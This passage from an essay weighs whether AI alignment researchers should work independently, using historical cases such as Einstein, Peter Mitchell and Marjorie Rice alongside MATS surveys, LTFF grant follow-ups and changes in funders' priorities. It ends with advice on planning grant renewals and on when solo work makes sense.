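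Einstein also had a professor to talk to. Alfred Kleiner held the only physics chair at the University of Zurich, and Einstein showed him a first dissertation in November 1901. A letter quoted in *Light Quanta and Molecules* describes how Einstein spent a whole afternoon that December explaining to Kleiner his ideas about moving bodies and electricity, the subject of his relativity paper three and a half years later. Einstein reported that Kleiner was less stupid than he had thought. He withdrew that dissertation and gave up on a doctorate for a while, but Kleiner was one of the two reviewers who approved a new dissertation in 1905.

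Einstein's most important reader was Michele Besso, an engineer six years older than him. *Einstein and Besso* (Bracco, 2014) describes the two discussing science almost daily in Milan between 1899 and 1901. In 1904 Besso joined Einstein at the Patent Office, and they could talk on the way to and from work. Einstein thanked Besso in the relativity paper for "several valuable suggestions", and later recalled that the central idea had come to him through their discussions. He said he couldn't have found a better sounding board in the whole of Europe. Besso was a peer with no authority over the work, and he met Einstein far more often than most advisors meet a grantee.

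The Olympia Academy, the discussion club that Einstein started with two friends, probably contributed less directly. It began in 1902, when Maurice Solovine answered Einstein's newspaper advertisement for physics lessons. Einstein soon decided that free discussion would be more fun. Conrad Habicht, who was writing a doctorate in mathematics, joined them, and the three read Hume, Mach and Poincaré together. The club had mostly broken up by the time Einstein wrote the 1905 papers. Weinstein (2012), in *Albert Einstein's close friends and colleagues from the Patent Office*, quotes letters in which Einstein begged Habicht to visit after Habicht had moved away. In May 1905 Einstein offered Habicht four papers in exchange for a copy of Habicht's thesis.

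Working outside a university still had disadvantages. Weinstein thinks Einstein knew little of the latest publications because he spent eight hours a day in the patent office. Einstein didn't know the work of the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, so his early papers on statistical mechanics reached results that Gibbs had also found.

Einstein also made a mistake that nobody caught for years. His dissertation calculated how much thicker a liquid becomes when it contains small solid particles. If the particles fill 2% of the volume, his formula gave a 2% increase in viscosity, but the correct increase is 5%. Both reviewers had praised his calculations. Einstein rechecked his work in 1910, after a French experimenter measured a larger effect than the formula predicted. He found nothing wrong and asked his former student Ludwig Hopf to look. Hopf found the error he had missed, and Einstein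 published a correction in 1911.

Einstein's case is good evidence that a trained physicist with a trusted critic can choose his own problems, but it is little evidence about a newcomer who lacks both the training and the critic. Einstein also had a salary of 3,500 francs a year that didn't depend on his research, so he could drop a bad idea without explaining it to a funder.

### Peter Mitchell's private laboratory

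Peter Mitchell, a British biochemist, set up his own institute in a country house in Cornwall. He won the 1978 Nobel Prize for Chemistry for explaining how cells capture energy. He proposed that cells make ATP, the molecule that stores energy, by pushing protons to one side of a membrane and letting them flow back, which drives the reaction much as water drives a turbine. Most biochemists had thought that cells made ATP through unstable chemical intermediates.

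Mitchell published this theory in 1961, while he still worked at Edinburgh University. *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Peter Dennis Mitchell FRS* (Hayward, Nardone and Powell, 1997) records that he started research at Cambridge in 1942 and got his doctorate in 1951, after the university initially rejected his thesis. He left Edinburgh in 1963 because of severe stomach ulcers. When he began work in Cornwall two years later, he was an established scientist with conventional research experience and a theory to test.

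Mitchell and his brother endowed the institute with about £240,000 in company shares, so Mitchell didn't have to persuade a funder that his unpopular theory was right before he could test it. Strong evidence for the theory had accumulated by 1970, nine years after he proposed it. A researcher on six-month grants would have needed about 18 renewals to keep working for that long.

He didn't work alone there either. Jennifer Moyle, who had worked with him at Cambridge and Edinburgh, did much of the experimental work along with other members of the group. According to the Nobel Prize's *Peter Mitchell*, the institute could never afford more than three permanent researchers. But more than 150 other scientists visited and stayed for a time over twenty years, and Mitchell wrote constantly to leading figures in his field.

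The visitors and letters mattered because private money could have let Mitchell ignore his critics. In 1983 he hosted a conference on whether a particular enzyme pumps protons across the membrane. At most eight of the twenty participants could sit at the table at once, which presumably made it harder to avoid a direct argument. By 1985 the evidence had established that the enzyme does pump protons, and Mitchell changed his mind.

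Even the endowment wasn't enough in the long run. The institute was at risk of closing in the year Mitchell won the Nobel Prize, and he spent much of his last decade raising money. The laboratory later moved to University College London, where his successor still ran it, according to SCI's *Interview with Prof Peter Rich* (2016).

### Marjorie Rice and the experts she reached by post

Einstein and Mitchell both had years of scientific training, but Marjorie Rice had only one year of high school mathematics. In July 1975, Martin Gardner wrote in his *Scientific American* column that mathematicians had found every type of convex pentagon that can tile the plane (cover a flat surface without gaps or overlaps). His readers soon showed that the list was incomplete, and Rice went on to find four new types.

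She listed the ways that corners of the tiles could meet. The angles around a point must add up to 360°, so each arrangement puts conditions on the pentagon's angles and sides. If no pentagon meets all the conditions, that arrangement is impossible. In one of her types, for example, four sides are equal, and two copies of one corner and one copy of another fit exactly around a point.

Rice wrote this down in symbols she had invented, which is usually a bad sign in unsupervised research. She sent her work to Gardner, who passed it to Doris Schattschneider, a mathematician who specialised in tilings. Schattschneider was sceptical at first, and the notation looked like hieroglyphics to her, but she could translate it and draw the tiling, and the result was correct. Quanta Magazine's *Marjorie Rice’s Secret Pentagons* (2017) reports that a later computer-assisted proof used the same approach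 to show that there are exactly 15 families, including Rice's four.

Martin Gardner regularly put strangers in touch with experts. Scientific American's *Math and Puzzle Fans Find Magic in Martin Gardner's Legacy* describes how a question about an unusual shape might go through him to Chicago, then to Japan or New Zealand, and come back with an answer a month later. A newcomer to alignment can post on a forum, but nobody there has the job of forwarding a promising idea to the person who could assess it. A funder could pay someone to do this for a few hours a week.

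Other amateurs have made discoveries in tiling. Richard James, a software engineer, found another new pentagon in 1975 after reading the same column, and Joan Taylor, an Australian amateur, discovered a tile in 2010 that covers the plane without repeating its pattern. Several successes in one small branch of mathematics suggest that the subject itself helps, since a beginner can understand the question and an expert can check an answer without trusting the person who found it.

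### Observers and mathematicians who share the work

Amateur astronomers have built this kind of checking into an organisation. They estimate the changing brightness of variable stars by comparing them with nearby stars of known brightness. If everyone uses the same comparison stars, a teacher in New Zealand and an engineer in France can contribute to one record. *The B & V Light Curves for Recurrent Nova T CrB* (2023), which traces one variable star's brightness back to 1842, finds that observers around the world largely used the same charts and that amateurs' estimates were as accurate as professionals'.

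British observers organised a section for variable star observing in 1890 (Shears, 2017, *Staying ahead of the curve*). The American Association of Variable Star Observers (AAVSO) followed in 1911 and now has members worldwide. It trains volunteers, checks their submissions automatically for basic errors, and has staff review the data, according to *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* (2014). It also puts amateurs in touch with professional astronomers who need observations.

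The American Association of Variable Star Observers (AAVSO) is cheap for the amount of work it supports. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* counts more than 74 million brightness measurements in its database and over 200 peer-reviewed publications from collaborations between amateurs and professionals. It has eight staff, supported by nearly 150 volunteers. In 2026 it gave up its office and planned to spend the savings on another staff scientist, so its members evidently don't need a shared building.

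Observers give up some freedom in return. They can choose which stars to watch, but the method is fixed, and professionals often decide what question the data will answer. Alignment researchers could copy this arrangement for tasks such as running a flattery test on many models with identical questions and scoring rules. It wouldn't help someone who is trying to work out which research questions to ask.

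The Polymath projects give participants more say in the research itself. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, began the first one on his blog in 2009 to find a new proof of a theorem about a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. Roughly, the theorem is that anyone who fills a fixed share of a large enough board must complete a line. In about six weeks, 27 people wrote some 800 mathematical comments and found the main ideas of a proof. Gowers had asked them to post small, half-formed thoughts instead of going away to polish them, so others could catch a mistake within hours rather than months.

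Most of the main contributors were professional mathematicians, though a schoolteacher took part too. Aubrey de Grey, who is from outside the profession and known for his work on ageing, has also started a Polymath project. In 2018 he made the first progress in decades on the problem of how many colours are needed to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must always differ. He found a set of 1,581 points for which four colours aren't enough, and the Polymath project then looked for smaller sets. Other people could check his answer by computer, so his lack of a mathematics post hardly mattered.

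Polymath projects don't always finish. One stalled on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, which Terence Tao solved alone in 2015 using an idea from the project and a suggestion from a reader of his blog. An open group may lose interest before solving a problem, but its record can still help someone solve it later.

### Institutes for independent scholars

The AAVSO and Polymath organise research on particular subjects, while the Ronin Institute and the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education (IGDORE) admit researchers from almost any subject. Jon Wilkins, an evolutionary biologist, founded the Ronin Institute in 2012 and named it after samurai without masters. IGDORE asks its members to share their methods and data openly.

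Membership mainly gives a researcher an affiliation to put on papers and a community of other independent scholars. The Ronin Institute has also administered research grants, and Theiss Research, an American charity, offers a similar service. These institutes generally don't pay members a salary. They have relied on donations, volunteers and a share of any grants they handle.

This makes them closer to a fiscal sponsor than to an employer. An affiliation may get an email answered, but it doesn't mean anyone at the institute has read the work. The grantee studying flattery would probably benefit most from joining by meeting a statistician or psychologist outside the alignment community. Organisations that depend on a few volunteers can also change quickly. Before naming one in a grant application, a researcher should ask whether it is admitting members, whether it can receive money from that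 funder, and who would take over if the current staff left.

### People who worked alone and found nothing

Underwood Dudley, an American mathematician, spent years collecting mistaken mathematical work, much of it from people trying to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Pierre Wantzel had proved in 1837 that no such method exists. In *Mathematical Cranks* (1992) and *The Trisectors* (1994), Dudley describes people who kept trying, some for decades. A typical trisector was an older man who remembered some school geometry and took "impossible" to mean that nobody had managed it yet.

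Trisectors worked on a checkable problem, and many of them wrote to experts, but they still made errors. Their methods often gave a close approximation that looked perfect when drawn on paper. When a mathematician pointed out the error, some decided that the mathematician was closed-minded. Dudley sent them the exact size of the error for several angles, which was harder to dismiss than a general statement that they must be wrong.

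Training in a neighbouring subject isn't enough protection either. Dudley criticised an engineer who had published a paper claiming to find a flaw in the proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. The successful researchers responded differently to criticism. Mitchell changed his mind about the enzyme, and Einstein asked Hopf to look for a mistake he hadn't been able to find on his own.

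We can't use Dudley's collection to estimate how often solo researchers fail. He mostly heard from people confident enough to write to mathematicians, and the trisectors had chosen a problem with no solution. Someone who worked on an open problem for five years and quietly gave up wouldn't appear in his books. Famous successes like Einstein's are biased in the other direction, because people rarely write biographies of solo researchers whose theories failed.

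Without the failures, we can't even learn from successes what helps. Suppose 1,000 people work alone on hard problems, with these invented results:

| | Has an expert to write to | Has nobody |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 100 | 900 |
| People who succeed | 5 | 9 |
| Success rate | 5% | 1% |

People who had an expert to write to were five times as likely to succeed as those who didn't. But most of the 14 who succeeded had no such expert, so a historian who studied only them might conclude that experts don't matter. The cases of Einstein, Mitchell and Rice could mislead in the opposite direction, because they were chosen here for their well-documented support. They show how a correspondent can help, but not how much difference one makes on average.

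Defenders of the Einstein comparison can accept all this and still argue that rare discoveries are worth the cost. If a $50,000 grant has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a founding result, each such result costs $25 million on average, which a funder might consider cheap. But the same reasoning supports paying for guidance. The $3,900 estimated earlier for an advisor adds about 8% to the price of the grant, so hiring one is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 8%, from 1 in 500 to better than about 1 in 463. tsvibt worries that advisors would talk people out of the unconventional ideas most likely to succeed, which would make hiring them a bad investment.

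### Which conditions alignment research meets

The successes share several conditions, though not every case meets all of them.

| Case | Prior training | How others could check the work | Who looked at it | Source of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | Physics diploma and earlier papers | Calculation and experiment | Besso, Kleiner, later Hopf | Patent Office salary |
| Mitchell | Doctorate and two decades of research | Laboratory experiments | Moyle and visiting scientists | Family endowment |
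| Rice | One year of high-school mathematics | Geometry and drawings | Schattschneider | None needed from research |
| Variable-star observers | Guides and practice | Other observers' estimates | Software and AAVSO staff | Usually none from observing |
| Polymath | Mostly professional mathematicians | Proof | Everyone in the discussion | Mostly university salaries |

Prior training is the easiest condition for alignment researchers to meet. Many grantees have a degree in computer science or have finished a programme such as MATS. Rice succeeded with much less training, but her problem needed only elementary geometry. Someone studying the internal activity of a language model needs to know statistics and machine learning, or they will repeat old work and miss ordinary errors.

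Alignment research meets the second condition only in part. Another person can rerun an experiment on an open model or check a mathematical proof, but checking whether the result matters is much harder. Mitchell's critics could measure protons in a laboratory, but nobody can yet test whether a method will keep working on AI systems more capable than any that exist. A theorem about machine goals could be correct but irrelevant to the systems that companies build.

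Unaffiliated researchers most often lack experts to correspond with. A busy senior researcher needs far longer to assess a stranger's new theory than a drawing of pentagons. A newcomer can improve the odds of a reply by sending something the reader can check in ten minutes, such as one graph and the data behind it.

None of these people had to produce a result within six months to pay the rent. Among alignment researchers, Steven Byrnes came closest to Einstein's arrangement because he started while working in industry, whereas Wentworth quit his job first. Starting part-time leaves fewer hours for research, but a researcher who doesn't need the next grant can more easily ask a critic the question Einstein asked Hopf.

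## Independent research as a step to a job or as a career

When a first grant is about to end, an independent researcher has to choose between looking for a job and continuing alone. Some only meant to work alone until somebody hired them, while others hope to do it for decades. In *Some advice on independent research*, Hobbhahn describes a paradox that seems to count against both plans.

Doing good research alone takes an agenda, basic research skills, self-discipline and some way of catching one's own mistakes. Institutions often want to hire people who have all of these, so the people best suited to independent research can usually get a job instead. People who can't get a job will probably struggle on their own, because they are likely to lack some of these and nobody is responsible for teaching them.

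The argument assumes that employers can recognise capable people, which is doubtful. MATS (2026) found that fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings their mentors later gave them, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relationship with the ratings. These figures probably understate how informative applications are, because MATS could study only the people it had admitted, who resemble each other more than applicants in general do. Still, about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in summer 2026, and MATS must have turned down some who would have done well, so a rejection is weak evidence that someone can't do research.

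### Hobbhahn's exceptions in 2026

Hobbhahn calls the paradox "perceived" because he sees many exceptions. The most obvious is a side project, or a project of less than a year between other commitments, by someone who already has research training. A doctoral student in another field can spend six months on alignment without first having to learn how to run an experiment. An account from Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, supports this exception. He said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average than those with less.

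Another exception is a researcher whose agenda no organisation pursues. Kidd's account of the job market supports this exception. Most jobs are for what MATS calls "iterators", who develop existing lines of research through experiments. Hardly any employers advertise for "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research, and successful connectors typically run organisations they founded. Hobbhahn's paradox assumes that a good agenda makes a researcher attractive to employers, but an employer may prefer someone who will carry out the employer's own agenda.

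Hobbhahn also thought independent work made sense while there were too few jobs, and hoped the shortage would be temporary. According to Kidd, by January 2026 Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and FAR.AI and MATS were doubling. Hiring managers told MATS that they had money and vacancies but couldn't find enough people who met their standard. Managers at the largest companies often manage 10 to 20 people, so they want recruits who justify the extra attention and can soon manage others. Working independently until more jobs open is therefore a worse plan than it was, unless the work brings the researcher closer to the standard hiring managers want.

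Kidd says employers want published work, technical ability and references from people they trust. A researcher working alone can publish, and can learn to program or direct AI agents, but has few chances to earn a reference and usually has nobody to manage. Kidd expects management ability to become the scarcest skill within a year or two, as AI takes over more of the technical work.

The remaining exceptions are people who want part-time work, a particular location or complete freedom. More jobs help them only if the jobs offer those things. In spring 2024, 45% of the researchers on MATS's four-month extension worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Someone with young children in a city without a safety organisation may find a grant more practical than a job in Berkeley.

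### What became of early grantees

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the best public follow-up of LTFF grantees. It covers grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had about two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each person on Google and two forums, and compared what he found with what the grant was expected to achieve.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
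|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. If the six grants with little information all did too, the figure would be 74%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the successful grants' share of the money. He found that disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately took risks.

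These ratings can't be used to estimate how often independent alignment research succeeds, partly because the sample included a maker of educational videos and a community centre in Moscow. Sempere also worked quickly, mostly without contacting anyone, and left out five more grants because of conflicts of interest. The ratings also depend on visible output. Sempere rated the videos as more successful than expected because their average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he couldn't tell whether they had led anyone to become a researcher.

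Sempere was inclined to treat grants with little information as failures until he followed up some cases and learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A busy funder or employer may not follow up, so people who work alone could have such work mistaken for failure. Sempere kept his individual assessments private, partly to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk, so other researchers can't learn from the failures.

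He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had done a similar evaluation. Nobody seems to have published one for the much larger group the LTFF funded afterwards.

### How many MATS alumni work alone

MATS has surveyed its alumni several times. In the first half of 2024, it received replies from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. According to MATS, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment, and 29%, about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently. Even if no one who didn't reply was independent, those 21 would make up 13% of all alumni from those programmes.

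The results don't show how long anyone had been independent. Respondents had finished MATS about six months to two years earlier. Some of the 21 may have worked independently the whole time, while others may have just left a job or been about to start one. MATS would have to survey the same people every year to find out whether independence is usually a temporary stage or a career.

MATS contacted the 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research, four were on doctoral programmes and three had no work. Several people said they were continuing independent research while they looked for a permanent post. Almost all of those who answered an earlier survey had hoped to join an existing safety organisation, as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI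 company and succeeded, though one person got a technical job at one outside safety.

For these people, independent research was often a way to keep working while they looked for something else. Often the only difference between an independent researcher and someone with no work is a grant, so the six independent researchers may have been in a similar position to the three unemployed alumni. MATS considered the three alumni's unemployment partly its own failure and planned more career coaching, including backup plans for people who didn't get their first choice.

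Later figures are harder to use. MATS received 123 replies to a survey in the third quarter of 2025, mostly from recent cohorts. The results table lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at leading AI companies and 94% as working at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying text gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more across cohorts. The table probably contains a coding error. In a 2026 recruitment notice, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded start-ups, but it didn't report how many work alone.

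### Good programmes or good applicants?

MATS alumni publish a lot. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the programme. But respondents can't observe what they would have done otherwise, and those who liked the programme were probably more likely to reply.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* provides direct evidence of a selection effect. It used applicants' education, test scores and experience to predict which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the prediction ranked the one who published higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. The samples contained only 21 to 87 fellows, and MATS tested its predictions on the same people it had used to make them, so the true accuracy is lower. The result still shows that some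 of the difference existed before anyone met a mentor.

Sempere similarly noticed that LTFF grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do had clearly better results. A funder that backs only such people will have an impressive record even if its money makes little difference to them.

To measure what mentoring adds, we need to know what fellows would have done without it. Kidd thinks the right comparison for programmes like MATS is junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope "that a mentor responds to their emails". In winter 2023–24, 24% of MATS fellows said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, though they could choose more than one answer.

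MATS could make this comparison without running a new experiment. In summer 2026 it made offers to roughly 120 applicants and put about 63 others on a waiting list. It could follow the lowest-ranked people who got in and the highest-ranked people who didn't, and compare what they had done two years later. The two groups should have been about equally promising. Some of those who didn't get in will have worked alone on grants. One cohort would be too small, but several together might be enough to detect a large effect.

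Researchers could use the LTFF's old records to answer the same question about money. Because the fund's approval threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in late 2022, an applicant who scored 2.2 would have got a grant before the change but not after. If those who missed out were doing work as good as the grantees' two years later, the grants mattered less than the fund hoped. The comparison would be imperfect because the job market also changed over that period, but it would be much better than asking grantees whether the money helped.

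### Wentworth, Byrnes and people who stopped

John Wentworth is Hobbhahn's main example of someone who should be independent. His undergraduate courses covered much of what a doctoral programme would, and he worked as a data scientist. By the time he left that job in late 2018, he had written a fair amount on LessWrong and studied some problems about agency. He then spent a year trying several things before settling on alignment. He thought that someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted to do might need only a few months.

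At 29, Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 that year from grants, each of which took about a day to apply for. He has since supervised many MATS fellows, with results that Hobbhahn calls great, and Gretta Duleba has joined his research programme. He became a senior researcher in the ways that matter most to a field, because other people learn from him and pursue his ideas. But he had unusual preparation and worked closely with David Lorell, so his career is poor evidence that a beginner could do the same alone.

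Steven Byrnes took much less financial risk because he started alignment as a hobby, his fourth intense one, while working full-time and raising children. His first contribution was an introductory talk. He gave it to one audience and tried unsuccessfully to arrange a second. He found it easier to study a subject when he had a use for it.

In about June 2020 he began looking for money to do research full-time. He couldn't join an organisation because he didn't want to move. The LTFF rejected his application and told him exactly what he would need to reapply, but he found the advice hard to follow in his limited free time. He was still working through it when another funder offered him a grant, so he never had a gap in his income.

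If Byrnes had quit his job in 2019, he would have needed enough savings to live on for more than a year before he applied, and the rejection might have ended his research. He also warns that hobbies this intense are exhausting and that some jobs leave no time or energy for them.

Accounts by people who gave up are rarer. rmoehn went back to software after his four years in Kagoshima, and blamed his own research plan. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had tried living on short grants and found it too stressful to continue. They had also been applying for years to every safety job that fitted their constraints, and were beginning to doubt that they would add much if they got one. Their reasons were about hiring and money, which a better advisor or peer group could not have fixed.

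Hobbhahn left independent research for a different reason. He had enjoyed it, and it became a step to founding Apollo Research, with a mentored programme (MATS) and colleagues in between. One survey respondent said that Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS.

### The case for treating it as a bridge

People who see independent research as a step to a job worry that it may last too long. Someone who works alone for two years and produces little will have little to show an employer, whereas someone who finishes a mediocre doctorate still has the degree. Solo researchers also miss the chance to learn by watching more experienced people, which is how most researchers become senior. If the field is short of senior researchers, funding many juniors to work alone may leave it just as short several years later.

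One LTFF manager saw grants to individuals partly as a way to give talented people room to develop while organisations grew, and expected such grants to become a smaller share of the fund's work. He guessed that most safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. He thought some other managers were more enthusiastic about independent research as a long-term career.

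The growth rates Kidd reported in 2026 are far higher, so either that guess was too cautious or new staff are getting less mentoring. The second explanation is plausible, since Kidd believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them. Meeting each of them for an hour a week would take nearly half of a 40-hour week. A job therefore doesn't guarantee close supervision, but even an employee with little supervision has colleagues nearby and a salary that continues after a failed experiment.

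### The case for staying independent

The LTFF made the opposite case in late 2024, when it was asking for donations. AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, which allows a lot of work to happen, but people who work at a company, or hope to, have a reason not to criticise it. The LTFF argued that researchers outside the companies might be more willing to publicly disagree with them or say that one was acting irresponsibly. It was also prepared to fund unusual projects and areas that larger funders had abandoned.

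This argument is weaker when independent research is a step to a job. A researcher on a six-month grant who hopes to join Anthropic next year has almost as much reason to be tactful about Anthropic as an employee does. Independent researchers can criticize AI companies more freely only if they won't need the companies' approval later, which usually means they plan to stay outside the companies or could easily find other work.

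The money may not be independent of AI companies either. The LTFF pointed out that most other large funders had real or apparent conflicts of interest, such as donors with investments in AI companies. When it closed in 2026, the LTFF reported that funders were interested in how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees. A researcher who lives on that money is freer than an employee, because no manager approves their papers, but their donors' wealth may still depend on the companies doing well. Anyone who wants to be a critic should try to have several sources of income and disclose them publicly.

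The argument from neglected agendas is less vulnerable to these objections, because a researcher can want to study something AI companies ignore without being hostile to them. Kidd observes that few organisations hire people to develop new agendas, which suggests that some valuable work will happen outside them or not at all. But most agendas that nobody pursues are neglected for good reasons, and researchers can only find out whether theirs is one of these by showing it to people who might disagree.

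The two sides can both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Those who call independence a bridge are mostly thinking about what is good for a typical junior researcher, while those who defend it as a career are thinking about what the field would lack without independent researchers. The LTFF estimated that a minimal programme costing $1 million a year would support two to five full-time independent researchers, alongside five to ten people in training or changing careers, and thought this was probably too few. Still, the case for independence as a career supports having a modest number of capable outsiders, and doesn't show that working alone is a good choice for most people who want to enter the field.

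### Funders' changing preferences

The LTFF used to pay for many beginners to learn about alignment. By late 2024 it was making fewer of those grants, partly because courses and mentored programmes had taken over much of the training of newcomers. It expected to favour people in the middle of successful careers and people who already had some training, such as MATS fellows, more than two-thirds of whom usually applied to the fund. The LTFF also admitted that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor", and thought that trainees probably gained a lot from having mentors and an organisation around them.

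This change fits Sempere's finding about prior experience, but it makes it harder for newcomers to start. They now have to get into a programme or do unpaid work, as Byrnes did, before a funder is likely to pay for their first independent project. This gives people who can afford to work unpaid an advantage unrelated to their ability.

The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, has moved further towards funding organisations. When launching the fund in August 2026, EA Funds argued that the field has many ways to find and train people but too few organisations to employ them. It expects a large increase in donations and believes small early grants will persuade more people to become founders. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Individuals can still apply, and typical grants start at about $10,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

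The small number of grantmakers helps to explain the preference for organisations. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people make AI safety grants, and expects them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year. Split equally among 45 people, $1 billion would give each about $22 million a year to spend on a few organisations or on 220 individuals at $100,000 each. Nobody can assess that many individuals carefully. Hazell also describes headhunting founders as part of a grantmaker's job.

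The new emphasis suits someone starting a project better than someone in their fifth year of solo work. EA Funds wants to help people start new things, while many larger funders have minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. An established researcher who needs $100,000 a year to continue their work may be too far along for EA Funds and need too little money for the larger funders. Lightcone Commons, or a single donor who likes the work, might be more promising. A researcher might also feel pressure to found an organisation just to become easier to fund, and would then spend much of the week managing people instead of doing research.

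### Planning several years alone

Someone who wants to do three years of independent research should first work out how many grant renewals they will need. With six-month grants, they need five renewals after the first grant. If each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With one-year grants they need two, and the chance is 64%. The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody publishes renewal rates, but the calculation shows why even a strong researcher on short grants should expect an interruption.

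Savings or part-time work can help more than a slightly better application. If the researcher can get by after a refusal for long enough to try another funder, and that funder is also 80% likely to say yes, the chance of getting past each renewal rises to 96%, and the chance of getting past all five is 82%. The real benefit is smaller because two funders who read the same forum and ask the same referees will often agree, though Byrnes shows that they don't always.

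The researcher should also write down which of Hobbhahn's exceptions applies, because each gives a different reason to stop. A person who is independent because nobody has hired them should keep applying for jobs and mentored programmes during the grant, and ask after each rejection what was missing. If a year of solo work hasn't helped them get further in any hiring process, a second year of the same work probably won't either. For someone with a neglected agenda, job offers matter less than whether other researchers use the results. After two years, at least one person who isn't a friend should have built on the work or seriously tried to refute it.

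For most people the best order is probably to get research training, then do a mentored programme, and only then work alone. By that stage they have a referee and some collaborators, and know whether they can finish a project. This is slower than applying for a solo grant immediately, and some people can't get into a programme or move to one. They can still follow Byrnes and start in their spare time, which takes up their evenings but lets them keep their salary.

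Hobbhahn recommends that researchers who stay independent start guiding other people within a few years, because an agenda good enough to attract funding is probably worth more than one person's time. Supervising a student or a MATS fellow would also give a solo researcher the management experience that employers want, in case they later look for a job.
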